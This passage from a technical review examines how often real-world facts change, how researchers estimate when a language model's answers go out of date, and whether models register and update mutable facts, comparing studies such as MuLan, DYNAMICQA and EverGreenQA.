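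| head coach | 1,082 | part of | 75 | residence | 14 |
| significant event | 600 | location | 70 | child organisation | 12 |
| head of government | 467 | head of state | 66 | cast member | 10 |

Employer, position held and sports team account for 72% of the records. *PRISM Edit* attributes this skew to "real-world knowledge update frequency", but that can explain only part of it. Employer has 350 times as many records as spouse, and people do not change jobs 350 times as often as they remarry.

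One reason for the gap is that a marriage counts only if it follows an earlier one, which excludes first marriages and divorces without remarriage. Even so, 25 remarriages in about three years is implausibly few for all the people on Wikidata. Contributors probably leave many marriages undated or add them late.

The number of records also depends on how many subjects a relation has. Head of government has seven times as many records as head of state, but it also covers cities, and one of its records is Toronto's change of mayor from John Tory to Olivia Chow. Readers can't tell from these counts whether prime ministers leave office sooner than presidents without knowing how many countries, regions and cities have dated entries.

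Some of the records are not changes in the sense used here, since a second award or degree does not cancel the first. Awards, education and significant events together make up about 10% of the set. The builders checked that the two periods in each pair do not overlap, and found this to be true for 99.96% of records. But two awards from different years pass this check even though the winner still has both.

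Removing duplicates may lower some counts too. Records were treated as duplicates if they had the same old object, new object and start date, even if their subjects differed. Two researchers who left the same university for the same institute on the same day would count as one change. This affects employers more than heads of government, because many people can share an employer, while a new prime minister usually takes over only one government.

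### Estimating the share of outdated answers

If a reliable rate is available, it gives a rough forecast of how many of a model's answers will be out of date. The simplest assumption is that every fact of a relation has the same chance of changing in any short period, however long it has already lasted. With a mean duration of $d$ years, a fraction $1/d$ of the remaining facts changes per year. The share still current shrinks by the same proportion in each period, so among answers that were correct at the knowledge cutoff, the share outdated $t$ years later is

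$$1 - e^{-t/d}$$

The durations in this table are illustrative and do not describe any particular relation.

| Mean duration | Outdated after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 63% | 92% |
| 5 years | 18% | 33% | 63% |
| 20 years | 5% | 10% | 22% |

Two years after its cutoff, a model would give outdated answers for a third of the facts that last five years on average, and for nearly two thirds of those that last two years on average. These figures exclude answers that were already wrong at the cutoff, and they do not account for old answers becoming correct again. For example, a model from 2020 that named Donald Trump as president of the United States was out of date from January 2021 and right again from January 2025.

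Of the 322 test questions that Zhang and Choi used, 157 (49%) had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. If answers changed at a constant rate, each would last about four and a half years on average. The questions came from a set chosen because their answers depend on time, so the share for ordinary questions would be lower.

### Where a constant rate fails

Fixed terms of office most clearly break the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose many countries elect presidents for exactly four years, without re-election, and their elections are spread evenly over time. Two years after the cutoff, half of the answers are out of date, compared with 39% under a constant rate with the same average. After four years, all of them are, compared with 63%. The formula is even less useful for a single country. The answer will probably hold for almost four years if the president took office a week before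 the cutoff, but for only about a week if the term had a week left.

Pletenev and colleagues group changed answers from older test sets by how predictable the change was. Routine or scheduled changes include the host of the next Winter Olympics. The reference answer was Beijing, but by 2025 the correct answer was Milan, and it was due to change again when Milan's Games took place in February 2026. Occasional changes include a new spouse or a footballer's move to another club. Among the least predictable are changes in which country has Africa's largest economy and who is fifth in line to the British throne. Scheduled changes can be dated from a calendar, while the others are better described by a rate.

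How often footballers change teams also depends on the stage of their career. Shrinivasan and Razniewski plotted the time between 20,756 team changes by 5,000 players, including gaps of one, six and nine years between Ronaldo's moves from 2002 to 2018. They caution that such a plot treats the gaps as independent, whereas players tend to move every year early on and only every three or four years later. The gaps also leave out each player's current spell at a team. Since long spells are more likely to be still running, an average of completed spells tends to be too short.

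A single average can be very misleading when it covers facts that last for very different times. In another invented case, half of a relation's facts at the cutoff have a mean duration of one year and half have a mean duration of 20 years. The overall mean is 10.5 years, for which the formula predicts that 17% will be out of date after two years. Applying it to each half separately gives 86% and 10%, or 48% overall. The combined rate of change also falls over time, because the short-lived facts change first and the remaining facts are mostly durable.

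*Not All Memories Age the Same* finds a falling rate in the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. It measures how long a piece of content lasts before a revision replaces it with something of sufficiently different meaning, and fits a curve in which the share surviving to age $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets the time scale. The rate is constant when $\kappa = 1$, falls with age when $\kappa < 1$, and rises with age when $\kappa > 1$. For the groups of Wikipedia content in which replacements occurred, $\kappa$ was between 0.17 and 0.70, so the older a piece of content was, the less likely an editor was to replace it soon. In simulated patient records, the rate rose for one group out of ten, chemotherapy drugs, which patients receive on a fixed schedule.

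These results are weak evidence about changes in the world. The median lifetime was 43 days for an article's opening sentence and about ten years for a field in its infobox, the summary table beside the text. Editors often rewrite an opening sentence when there is no new event to report. A falling rate could also come from mixing durable and short-lived content, as in the invented case, even if each piece had a constant rate. Either way, one constant rate for a broad class of facts is likely to fit poorly when used for forecasting.

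### Predicting how long a single fact will last

Fact duration prediction replaces the average for a relation with an estimate for each fact. In Zhang and Choi's version of the task, a system receives a statement and predicts how long it will stay true. They took 11,708 training examples from a set of questions covering 70 Wikidata relations. They measured each duration from the start of one answer to the start of the next, so an answer without a successor has no duration. They also used 24,089 news passages that mention a duration, such as the 12 months of a goalkeeper's new contract.

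Their system is based on BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words. They follow each statement with "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit of time. A small network then turns BERT's internal representation of the blanks into a prediction. One version assigns probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds to centuries, and another outputs a single duration.

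They tested both on real search questions, for which annotators had recorded the current and previous answers and their start dates. Systems trained without any of these questions predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for a baseline that always gave the average. The mean error was still about eight years, compared with 10.6 for the baseline, so some predictions must have been wrong by decades. Training on Wikidata relations worked much better than training on news alone, probably because the durations in the news passages were less like those in the test.

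Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to adjust the confidence of two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answers from its weights alone, while DPR retrieves passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Judged by the correct answers for 2021 instead of 2018, T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% and DPR's from 37.9% to 17.1%. If the original confidence is $c$ and $m$ years have passed since training, the adjusted confidence is

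$$c_m = c \sum_{d \ge m} P(d)$$

where $P(d)$ is the predicted probability that the fact lasts $d$ years. If a system is 80% confident and the predictor gives the fact a 60% chance of lasting at least three years, its confidence after three years drops to 48%. Under a constant rate, the sum would be $e^{-m/d}$, with $d$ as the mean duration.

The adjustment roughly halved the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The error fell from 0.265 to 0.131 for T5 and from 0.433 to 0.235 for DPR. Setting confidence to zero for every answer that had changed would have reduced it to 0.116 for T5 and 0.172 for DPR. The version that outputs a single duration helped less, although its duration estimates were slightly better on average. It can only keep the original confidence or cut it to zero, so a small error in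 the duration can have a large effect.

Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general. When Zhang and Choi subtracted the same amount from the confidence in every answer, chosen to give the same total reduction, the error was 0.180 for T5 and 0.259 for DPR. This achieved about three fifths of the full gain for T5 and nearly nine tenths for DPR, and estimates for individual facts accounted for the rest. Adjusting confidence with those estimates also hardly improved the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, T5 went from 0.766 to 0.765 and DPR from 0.629 to 0.654.

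Zhang and Choi point out that they tested only one three-year gap on 322 questions. The system will also be too confident when a fact changes unusually early, and the pace of change can shift, as with the world's tallest building. Every test question had a previous answer, so the results do not show how the system would treat facts that have never changed.

Their method also ignores when an answer became true. For the last volcanic eruption in Iceland, the 2018 answer was 2010, and the system predicted that this answer would last ten years. Eight of those years had passed by 2018, so a change was to be expected by 2021, and a volcano did erupt in March of that year. The method missed the change because it compared the predicted ten years with only the three years since training. It would make the same mistake with a president near the end of a fixed term. Wikidata often lacks the start date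 needed to avoid this mistake, and it often lacks the end date that would show when an answer expired.

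## Whether models register that a fact can change

The duration estimates described above came from a separate system trained to produce them. A language model might learn something similar by itself. In its training text, words such as "former" and "until 2019" often appear next to employers and head coaches, but seldom next to places of birth.

Three claims about whether models register mutability are easy to confuse. The first is that models are less confident about mutable facts. The second is that researchers can tell mutable facts from immutable ones by a model's internal activations. The third is that models use the difference when they answer, for example by looking up a head coach but not a place of birth. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model may be unsure of head coaches only because its training data contains little about them, and its activations may contain information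 that never affects its output.

### Confidence

Fierro and colleagues tested MuLan's three classes on LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon, each with about seven billion parameters, and on a version of each trained to follow instructions. The models completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the closest accepted answer. Confidence is the probability the model gave the first token of its answer. The table shows F1 out of 100, followed by confidence.

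| Model | F1: immutable, one object | F1: immutable, several objects | F1: mutable | Confidence: immutable, one object | Confidence: immutable, several objects | Confidence: mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 55.1 | 48.5 | 24.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA) | 53.1 | 49.9 | 31.8 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 56.4 | 50.9 | 32.1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
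| Falcon | 50.9 | 45.2 | 17.3 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 48.2 | 45.2 | 24.0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Confidence falls from left to right for every model. The first drop is expected when several answers are right. Fierro and colleagues take the second drop as a sign that models may treat mutable facts differently. The second drop is small in Llama-2-Chat, whose confidence on mutable facts still averages 79%, although its F1 is only 32.

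The classes also differ in how well known their subjects are. Subjects of mutable facts have Wikipedia pages in 65 languages on average, compared with 87 and 103 for the two immutable classes, so the models' training data probably contains less about them. Fierro and colleagues account for this difference in their other experiments but not in this one.

F1 also depends on the kind of answer. Llama-2 averages an F1 of 13.5 on the seven mutable relations whose object is a person, and 41.9 on the other six. The second figure is much closer to the 50.7 for immutable relations with several objects, so most of the gap in F1 comes from questions that ask for a person's name. Fierro and colleagues don't break down confidence by relation as they do F1, so it is unclear how much of the drop in confidence has the same cause.

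Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with four of the six models and added three sizes of a newer one, Gemma 3. Llama-2's confidence was about a third lower than in the original, but the three values, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.18, were in the same order.

| Gemma 3 | Immutable, one object | Immutable, several objects | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
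| 4 billion | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 12 billion | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The second drop shrinks from 0.13 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the largest, although the largest model's F1 is still 16 points lower for mutable facts than for immutable facts with several objects. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the 12-billion-parameter model shows that a model can be much less accurate on mutable facts while being hardly less confident.

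Dey and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the *DYNAMICQA* questions, where all four models were slightly more confident about temporal facts than static ones, by 0.01 to 0.04. *DYNAMICQA* uses the same relations for both kinds of fact, which removes one weakness of MuLan. But it labels facts as temporal based on edit counts, and 1,369 of its 2,495 temporal facts had a count of two, just one more than the static facts, so many of them may never have changed.

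Dey and colleagues also measured semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's repeated answers to the same question differ more in meaning. In all three models tested, entropy was higher for temporal facts than for static ones when the question came without a supporting passage, and lower when it came with one. They see no trend in these results.

The MuLan result appears only weakly with ordinary questions. Pletenev and colleagues took 400 questions from their test set, half evergreen and half mutable, and measured the uncertainty of 11 open models by perplexity and by how widely each model spread its probability at each token. These measures correlated with the evergreen label at 0.17 to 0.35. The strongest correlation accounts for only about an eighth of the variation, so low confidence is a poor way to identify mutable facts.

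### How a probe for mutability works

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. If the probe can predict a property of the input from these vectors, they contain information about that property. Fierro and colleagues trained one probe to separate mutable relations from immutable relations with one object, and another to separate mutable relations from immutable relations with several objects.

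1. They turned each triple, including its object, into a sentence, using one of five templates for the relation.
2. They ran the sentence through the model and kept the last layer's vector $h$ for the last token.
3. They trained a linear probe, which gives each number in $h$ a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the fact is mutable.
4. They tested the probe on relations and subjects that it had not seen in training.

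Without the fourth step, a probe could succeed by recognising places of birth rather than detecting mutability. The mutable training relations were work location, head coach and head of government. For the first probe, the immutable ones were place of birth, native language and headquarters location. For the second, they were citizenship, languages spoken and twinned towns. Two more relations per class were used to choose settings. The test used the remaining eight mutable relations and either seven or five immutable ones.

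Accuracy on the new relations was 0.85 to 0.89 for the first probe and 0.74 to 0.88 for the second, depending on the model. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score.

A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, as Voita and Titov (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They trained a probe to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and on one layer it was 97.5% accurate. When they instead gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, a probe still learned these labels with 91.9% accuracy.

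Their alternative measures how many bits it would take to send someone the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. They agree in advance on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first batch of labels uncompressed, and both of them train the same probe on it. She then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. A label that the probe considered 99% likely costs 0.014 bits, and one that it considered 50% likely costs a full bit. After each batch they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and batches $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_S$, the total is

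$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first batch, and $q_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $i-1$ batches gives to the correct label $y_j$ of an example with activations $x_j$. This is one way to estimate the minimum description length. If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, nearly all the later batches are cheap. On the same ELMo layer, the real parts of speech took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, a far clearer difference than the one in accuracy.

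MuLan's first probe had 6,230 training examples with two possible labels, so sending the labels uncompressed takes 6,230 bits. With Llama-2's activations, encoding them took 537 bits, a compression of about 11.5. As a control, Fierro and colleagues assigned the labels to relations at random, and encoding them then took 4,722 bits. Across the six models, compression for the first probe was between 8.0 and 12.7 with the true labels and between 0.9 and 1.4 with random ones.

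The control is less convincing for the second probe. Alpaca's activations compressed the true labels 15.0 times and the random labels 7.5 times. With only six training relations, a random draw can easily group similar relations together, so the result depends a lot on the draw.

Fierro and colleagues use description length as their main measure, but they compute it on the training relations. A short description length therefore shows that three mutable relations are easy to tell apart from three immutable ones, which could be due to any consistent difference between the two groups. Accuracy on new relations is better evidence that models register mutability itself.

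### Other explanations for the probe's success

Probe accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, requires one control to be the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets. MuLan's mutable and immutable sentences differ on the surface in several ways.

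The probes could be relying on the wording of the templates. To test this, Fierro and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts the words in the templates. It scored 0.64 for the first comparison and 0.60 for the second, well below most of the probes. This is a weak baseline, though, because it cannot connect "coach" with "manager" if only one of the words occurs in training, whereas a language model probably represents them as similar. A classifier that accounts for word meanings would be a harder test.

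Frequency is a less likely explanation. Fierro and colleagues sorted the test examples into ten groups by how many Wikipedia pages the subject has, as a proxy for how often the training text mentions it. In the third-lowest group, the first probe was right about 85% to 95% of the time, compared with 46% for a rule that calls every little-known subject's fact mutable. The probe also did better than such a rule among well-known subjects.

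They did not test for object type in this way, although their limitations section mentions it as a possible confound in the update experiment. None of the immutable training relations has a person as its object, while two of the three mutable ones do, so the probe could have learned to separate people from places and languages. As a rough estimate, a classifier that labels a relation mutable if its objects are people and immutable otherwise would be right about 10 of the 15 relations in the first comparison (0.67) and 9 of the 13 in the second (0.69). This assumes the classifier is always right or always wrong about each test relation.

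If it also counted organisations such as football teams and record labels as mutable, it would be right about 11 of 15 (0.73) and 11 of 13 (0.85). The first probe's accuracy is clearly higher, but the second's is about the same, and the second comparison is the one meant to separate mutability from having several answers. A cleaner experiment would compare relations with the same type of object, such as residence with place of birth, or record label with original broadcaster.

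The probe was also trained on very few relations, only three per class. Many properties separate two groups of three, and nothing in the training data favors mutability over the others. Some labels are doubtful too, since headquarters move and towns end twinning agreements. Dey and colleagues did not repeat the probing experiment, so these questions remain open.

Another problem is that when developers update a model in stages, mutable facts might stand out only because they were refreshed most recently. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that a linear probe could tell the first dataset's subjects from the last one's with over 90% accuracy, even for subjects the probe had not seen.

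Even a probe that detects mutability shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads. This is a particular concern with MuLan because the sentence given to the model already contains the object. The probe therefore reads a vector from a point where the answer has been supplied, and that vector cannot have influenced the choice of answer. A failed probe also proves little, because the information could be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

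### Whether models can tell when asked

Another method is to ask a model directly whether an answer will change. Pletenev and colleagues gave 12 models ten labelled examples, then asked them to classify questions in seven languages from their test set, EverGreenQA. The table shows weighted F1 averaged over the languages. Random guessing scores 0.637.

| Model | F1 | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
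| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.875 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.761 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 | Gemma 2 9B | 0.728 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 | Mistral 7B | 0.711 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.806 | Phi-3 Medium 4k | 0.503 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 | Phi-3 Medium 128k | 0.366 |

The best models can correctly classify most questions as evergreen (having an answer that doesn't change) or mutable, but their confidence hardly reflects this distinction. LLaMA 3.1 70B ranked first when asked directly for the classification, yet its uncertainty correlated with the evergreen label at only about 0.2.

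The researchers' classifier, EG-E5, scored 0.906, higher than all of these models. It is a fine-tuned version of E5-Large, a multilingual model that turns text into vectors and is small enough to run with little compute. The comparison favours EG-E5, which was trained on 3,487 questions of the same kind as the test, while the language models were given ten. On FreshQA, an older set of questions that Pletenev and colleagues used to choose between versions of the classifier, it averaged 0.848. It wrongly labelled evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as the reverse. Examples include the area of Liechtenstein and who won recognition as best actor in 2024. The researchers attribute the second error to the classifier not having the current date.

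Models do worse when they have to estimate how soon an answer will change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to choose among 12 periods, from "an hour" to "never". Accuracy was between 22% and 52% in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Gemma 3 27B had the best result and was within one period of the reference answer 79% of the time. Each reference answer is the most frequent of 13 responses from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the test partly measures agreement between models. The majority view of human annotators matched the reference answer for 76% of a sample of 240 questions.

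For some questions, how long an answer stays correct depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. Piryani and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to estimate this period for such questions, giving two different descriptions of the situation for each. With examples in the prompt, the model was right for 47% of the first descriptions and 45% of the second, but for both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%. The model seems to have often given the same estimate for both situations.

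Judging whether an answer has had time to change also requires the current date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimated the year a model treats as current in two ways, by asking for it and by inferring it from the verb tense the model prefers for events in different years. Fine-tuning towards a new year easily changed the stated year, but the year implied by verb tense reached the target in only one of eight models. A model that has learned to give the right year may therefore still treat events as if the year were earlier.

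### Whether models act on the difference

The best behavioural evidence comes from GPT-4o's use of web search. Pletenev and colleagues put the 400 questions to the model through its web interface and recorded when it searched. Both the human labels and EG-E5's predictions correlated with its searches at 0.66 or more, while no uncertainty measure exceeded 0.36. The uncertainty measures came from other models, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty might have predicted its searches better. The system as a whole treats changeable questions differently, but it is unclear whether the model itself distinguishes them or follows a search policy that OpenAI designed around them. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of knowledge cutoffs, warns that models with search can still miss questions that depend on time only implicitly, such as a request for health advice when the medical guidance has recently changed.

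Pletenev and colleagues also tested whether EG-E5 could help predict which of a model's answers are right. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, six sets of questions and five uncertainty measures, with and without EG-E5's estimate of whether the question is evergreen. They compared results on three metrics for each set, and the best score involved the estimate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The gains in separating right answers from wrong ones were small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding the estimate changed the best result by −0.02 to +0.03. The estimate alone scored between 0.47 and 0.52. Many evergreen questions are hard, and many answers to mutable questions have not changed yet.

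In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of stored and used information. They asked which facts had changed since a model's cutoff, not which facts can change. Their main test set has 1,342 facts from four mutable relations: head of government, head coach, chairperson and owner. For each of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, they compared Wikidata's answer at the model's cutoff with its answer in April 2026. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the start of the model's answer and tested it on other facts.

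The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one. Measures of confidence, uncertainty and consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. So even if models are less confident about mutable relations in general, their confidence barely indicates which mutable facts have gone out of date.

Because these changes came after the cutoff, the probe presumably detects signs that a change was likely. One such sign is how often the fact changed before. Elbadry and colleagues calculated a constant rate from each fact's earlier changes and used it to predict later ones. This method scored 0.71, while the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. The probe also worked on unfamiliar relations, averaging 0.82 when they trained it on 17 relations and tested it on an eighteenth.

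They also compared pairs of models on facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. With identical prompts, the model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that the signal depends on what each model has learned. But each model had its own probe, trained with labels based on that model's cutoff, so the probes may account for part of the difference.

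To test whether models use such information, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then removed that direction from the activations. This changed none of Llama-2-Chat's 300 answers and 4% to 9% of answers in three other models. The researchers suggest that models store the information but do not use it to produce an answer. However, the direction they removed is nearly perpendicular to the one their probe uses, so the effect of removing the probe's direction is still unknown.

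A developer can use the signal even if the model does not. In a simulation where a system could check 20% of its answers against Wikidata, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the constant rate and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first token. The probe requires access to the model's activations, and neither it nor MuLan's probe has been tried on a model with more than nine billion parameters. The most capable models in the other tests, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, are also well behind current models.

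## Whether mutable facts are easier to change through the prompt

An in-context edit or a retrieval system works only if the model answers from the new text in its prompt rather than from its weights. Mutable facts might be easier to update this way if training has taught the model that their answers can change. They might also be harder, because a model that has learned several answers to one question has more to override. Two 2024 studies led from the University of Copenhagen tested this and got opposite results. Fierro and colleagues found that most models updated mutable facts more readily than immutable ones. Marjanović and colleagues found that models updated temporal facts less readily than static ones, which would mean that retrieval works less well for the facts that most often need it.

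### Imagined facts in MuLan

Fierro and colleagues began with facts that each model had memorised, meaning that it answered them perfectly and with high confidence. They sampled equally from MuLan's three classes and as evenly as possible across relations. They then replaced each fact's object with another from the same relation and put the altered fact into a prompt of the form "Imagine that ... Then, ...", using a different template for each half. For example, they might have the model imagine that the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon plays for Chelsea and then complete a sentence about his team. An update succeeds if the model's top answer exactly matches the new object, and the update success rate is the share of facts successfully updated.

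| Model | Facts per class | Immutable, one object | Immutable, several objects | Mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 177 | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.588 |
| Alpaca | 406 | 0.734 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Llama-2 | 182 | 0.566 | 0.654 | 0.725 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2,138 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.526 |
| Falcon | 136 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.610 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 583 | 0.302 | 0.331 | 0.528 |

Fierro and colleagues give one fact count per model but don't say whether it covers one class of facts or all three. For the smaller samples, the rates correspond to whole numbers of facts only if the count covers one class.

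Mutable facts have the highest success rate in four of the six models. In Alpaca they are roughly level with immutable facts that have several objects, and in LLaMA they have the lowest rate. In Llama-2, mutable facts lead single-object immutable facts by 16 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points given 182 facts per class. Their 7-point lead over multi-object immutable facts could be due to chance. The 13-point deficit in LLaMA has a similar margin to the 16-point lead, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, since facts from the same relation tend to succeed or fail together.

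Well-known subjects might be harder to update, and MuLan's immutable facts have better-known subjects. To check this, Fierro and colleagues compared the classes of facts within groups whose subjects had similar frequency. In the three most frequent groups, mutable facts had the highest success rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and group, but in none of LLaMA's three. They found no clear trend in the less frequent groups.

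Restricting the test to memorised facts ensures the model has an old answer to override, but it leaves an unusual sample of mutable facts. Llama-2's F1 was 58 on positions held and 54 on sports teams, but under 3 on heads of government and about 7 on chairpersons, so very few of its memorised mutable facts can concern heads of government. Requiring high confidence also tends to remove facts for which the model has several competing answers, the facts that Marjanović and colleagues expect to be hardest to update.

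The word "imagine" also matters because it introduces the change as a supposition, not as something that has happened. It is ordinary for a footballer to change clubs, but absurd for Germany to move to another continent, and a chat model may reject the absurd supposition. A higher rate for mutable facts could therefore come from the plausibility of the supposition, and might not carry over to a prompt written as a news report.

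### Altered passages in DYNAMICQA

*DYNAMICQA* tests something closer to retrieval. Marjanović and colleagues started from an existing collection of about 14,000 trivia questions based on Wikidata. For each question, they looked for a passage on the subject's Wikipedia page that mentions the answer, and dropped about 2,000 questions for which they found none. They then made a second version of each passage by replacing the answer with a similar entity. For example, a passage naming James Cameron as the producer of the film *Titanic* would name somebody else instead.

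The labels come from Wikidata's edit history. A fact is temporal if the record for its subject and relation has more than one edit, and static if it has none. This gave 2,495 temporal questions, with up to 23 edits each, which the researchers compared with a random sample of 2,500 static ones. The rest of the set is the 694 disputable questions described earlier.

Each model answered every question first without a passage, then with the original passage, and then with the altered one. The two answers with a passage count as separate instances. An instance is persuaded if the model gives the passage's answer only after reading the passage. It is stubborn if the model repeats its first answer even though the passage gives a different one.

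| Model | Persuaded: static | Persuaded: temporal | Persuaded: disputable | Stubborn: static | Stubborn: temporal | Stubborn: disputable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

All three models are easier to persuade on static facts, by 17 to 19 points. Marjanović and colleagues call the first model "Llama-2", but it is the chat version, so the comparable MuLan result is 0.526 for mutable facts against 0.397 for single-object immutable ones. The two studies therefore found opposite results for the same model.

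In most persuaded instances, the passage does not override a memory. Half of the instances use an unaltered passage, so a model that cannot name a film's producer from memory can copy the name from the passage. Dey and colleagues found an error in the released code, which also compared answers given without a passage to the substitute answer. After they corrected it, Llama-2-Chat answered 23% of the static questions and 18% of the temporal ones correctly without a passage. *DYNAMICQA* thus mostly measures how well models use a passage when they cannot answer correctly without one, whereas MuLan tests only facts that the model can already recall.

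### The coherent persuasion score

A passage in the prompt can also move a model towards a new answer without the model adopting it. Marjanović and colleagues introduced the coherent persuasion score to measure such shifts by comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passage.

1. The model answers the question ten times without the passage and ten times with it, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
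2. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. This gives $R$ groups without the passage and $U$ groups with it.
3. Each answer has a probability distribution over the vocabulary, averaged over the tokens in the answer. Averaging these distributions within a group gives $p_{g_r}$ for a group without the passage and $p_{g_u}$ for a group with it.
4. The score for passage $c$ is the average difference between the two sets of groups:

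$$\mathrm{CP}(c) = \frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{g_r},\, p_{g_u}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The published definition of the group average is ambiguous, so step 3 follows the released code, as Dey and colleagues did.

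The score doesn't measure whether the model's answer moves toward the one in the passage. A passage that moves the model from Cameron to someone the passage never mentions can score as high as one that persuades it. The score can also be positive when the passage has no effect. If a model gives the same two answers with and without the passage, two of the four comparisons still pair different answers. The share of persuaded instances is easier to interpret.

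Temporal facts scored lower than static ones in every model, but only by 4% to 5%. Llama-2-Chat, for example, averaged 6.87 for static facts and 6.59 for temporal ones. Among temporal facts, its score tended to fall as the number of edits rose, but the correlation was only −0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation. Its score had a correlation of 0.10 with the subject's popularity. Marjanović and colleagues also ran a regression with several predictors. The number of edits had the largest coefficient for Llama-2-Chat, while for Mistral the object's popularity had a slightly larger one.

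### How each side explains its result

Marjanović and colleagues attribute their result to competing answers stored in the model's weights. On this view, a passage about a fact that has changed must override several stored answers, while a passage about a static fact must override only one. To look for evidence, they asked each question without a passage and measured the loss on the answer they wanted the model to adopt. The loss was higher for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones, which means the model gave those answers a lower probability before it saw a passage.

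The loss shows a difference in starting point but not its cause. Rare names could contribute, for instance, because they are improbable answers to almost any question. If competing answers were responsible, the models' answers without a passage should also vary more for temporal facts. Semantic entropy, which measures this variation, was slightly higher for temporal facts in Mistral and Qwen2 but lower in Llama-2-Chat. Within Llama-2-Chat's temporal facts, semantic entropy had almost no correlation with the persuasion score.

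Fierro and colleagues instead hypothesise that models encode mutable facts differently, and that this makes them easier to update. Their probes can separate the classes, with the reservations discussed earlier, but no experiment connects that result to the updates. One could check whether, within a single relation, the model more often updates the facts that a probe rates as more mutable.

The disagreement was already visible in 2024, and Marjanović and colleagues attributed it to the datasets. They argue that MuLan assigns mutability by relation, whereas they verified it for each fact through edits. Edits are weak verification, though, because most of the ones Shrinivasan and Razniewski checked were late additions or corrections. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper about that line of work, nevertheless repeats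 *DYNAMICQA*'s finding as a counter-intuitive result about retrieval.

The studies differ in so many steps that their headline numbers cannot show which step matters.

| | MuLan | DYNAMICQA |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a fact changeable | Its relation | The number of edits on Wikidata |
| Relations in the two groups | Different | The same |
| Facts tested | Memorised ones only | All, most of them unknown to the model |
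| New information | One imagined sentence, always false | A Wikipedia passage, original or altered |
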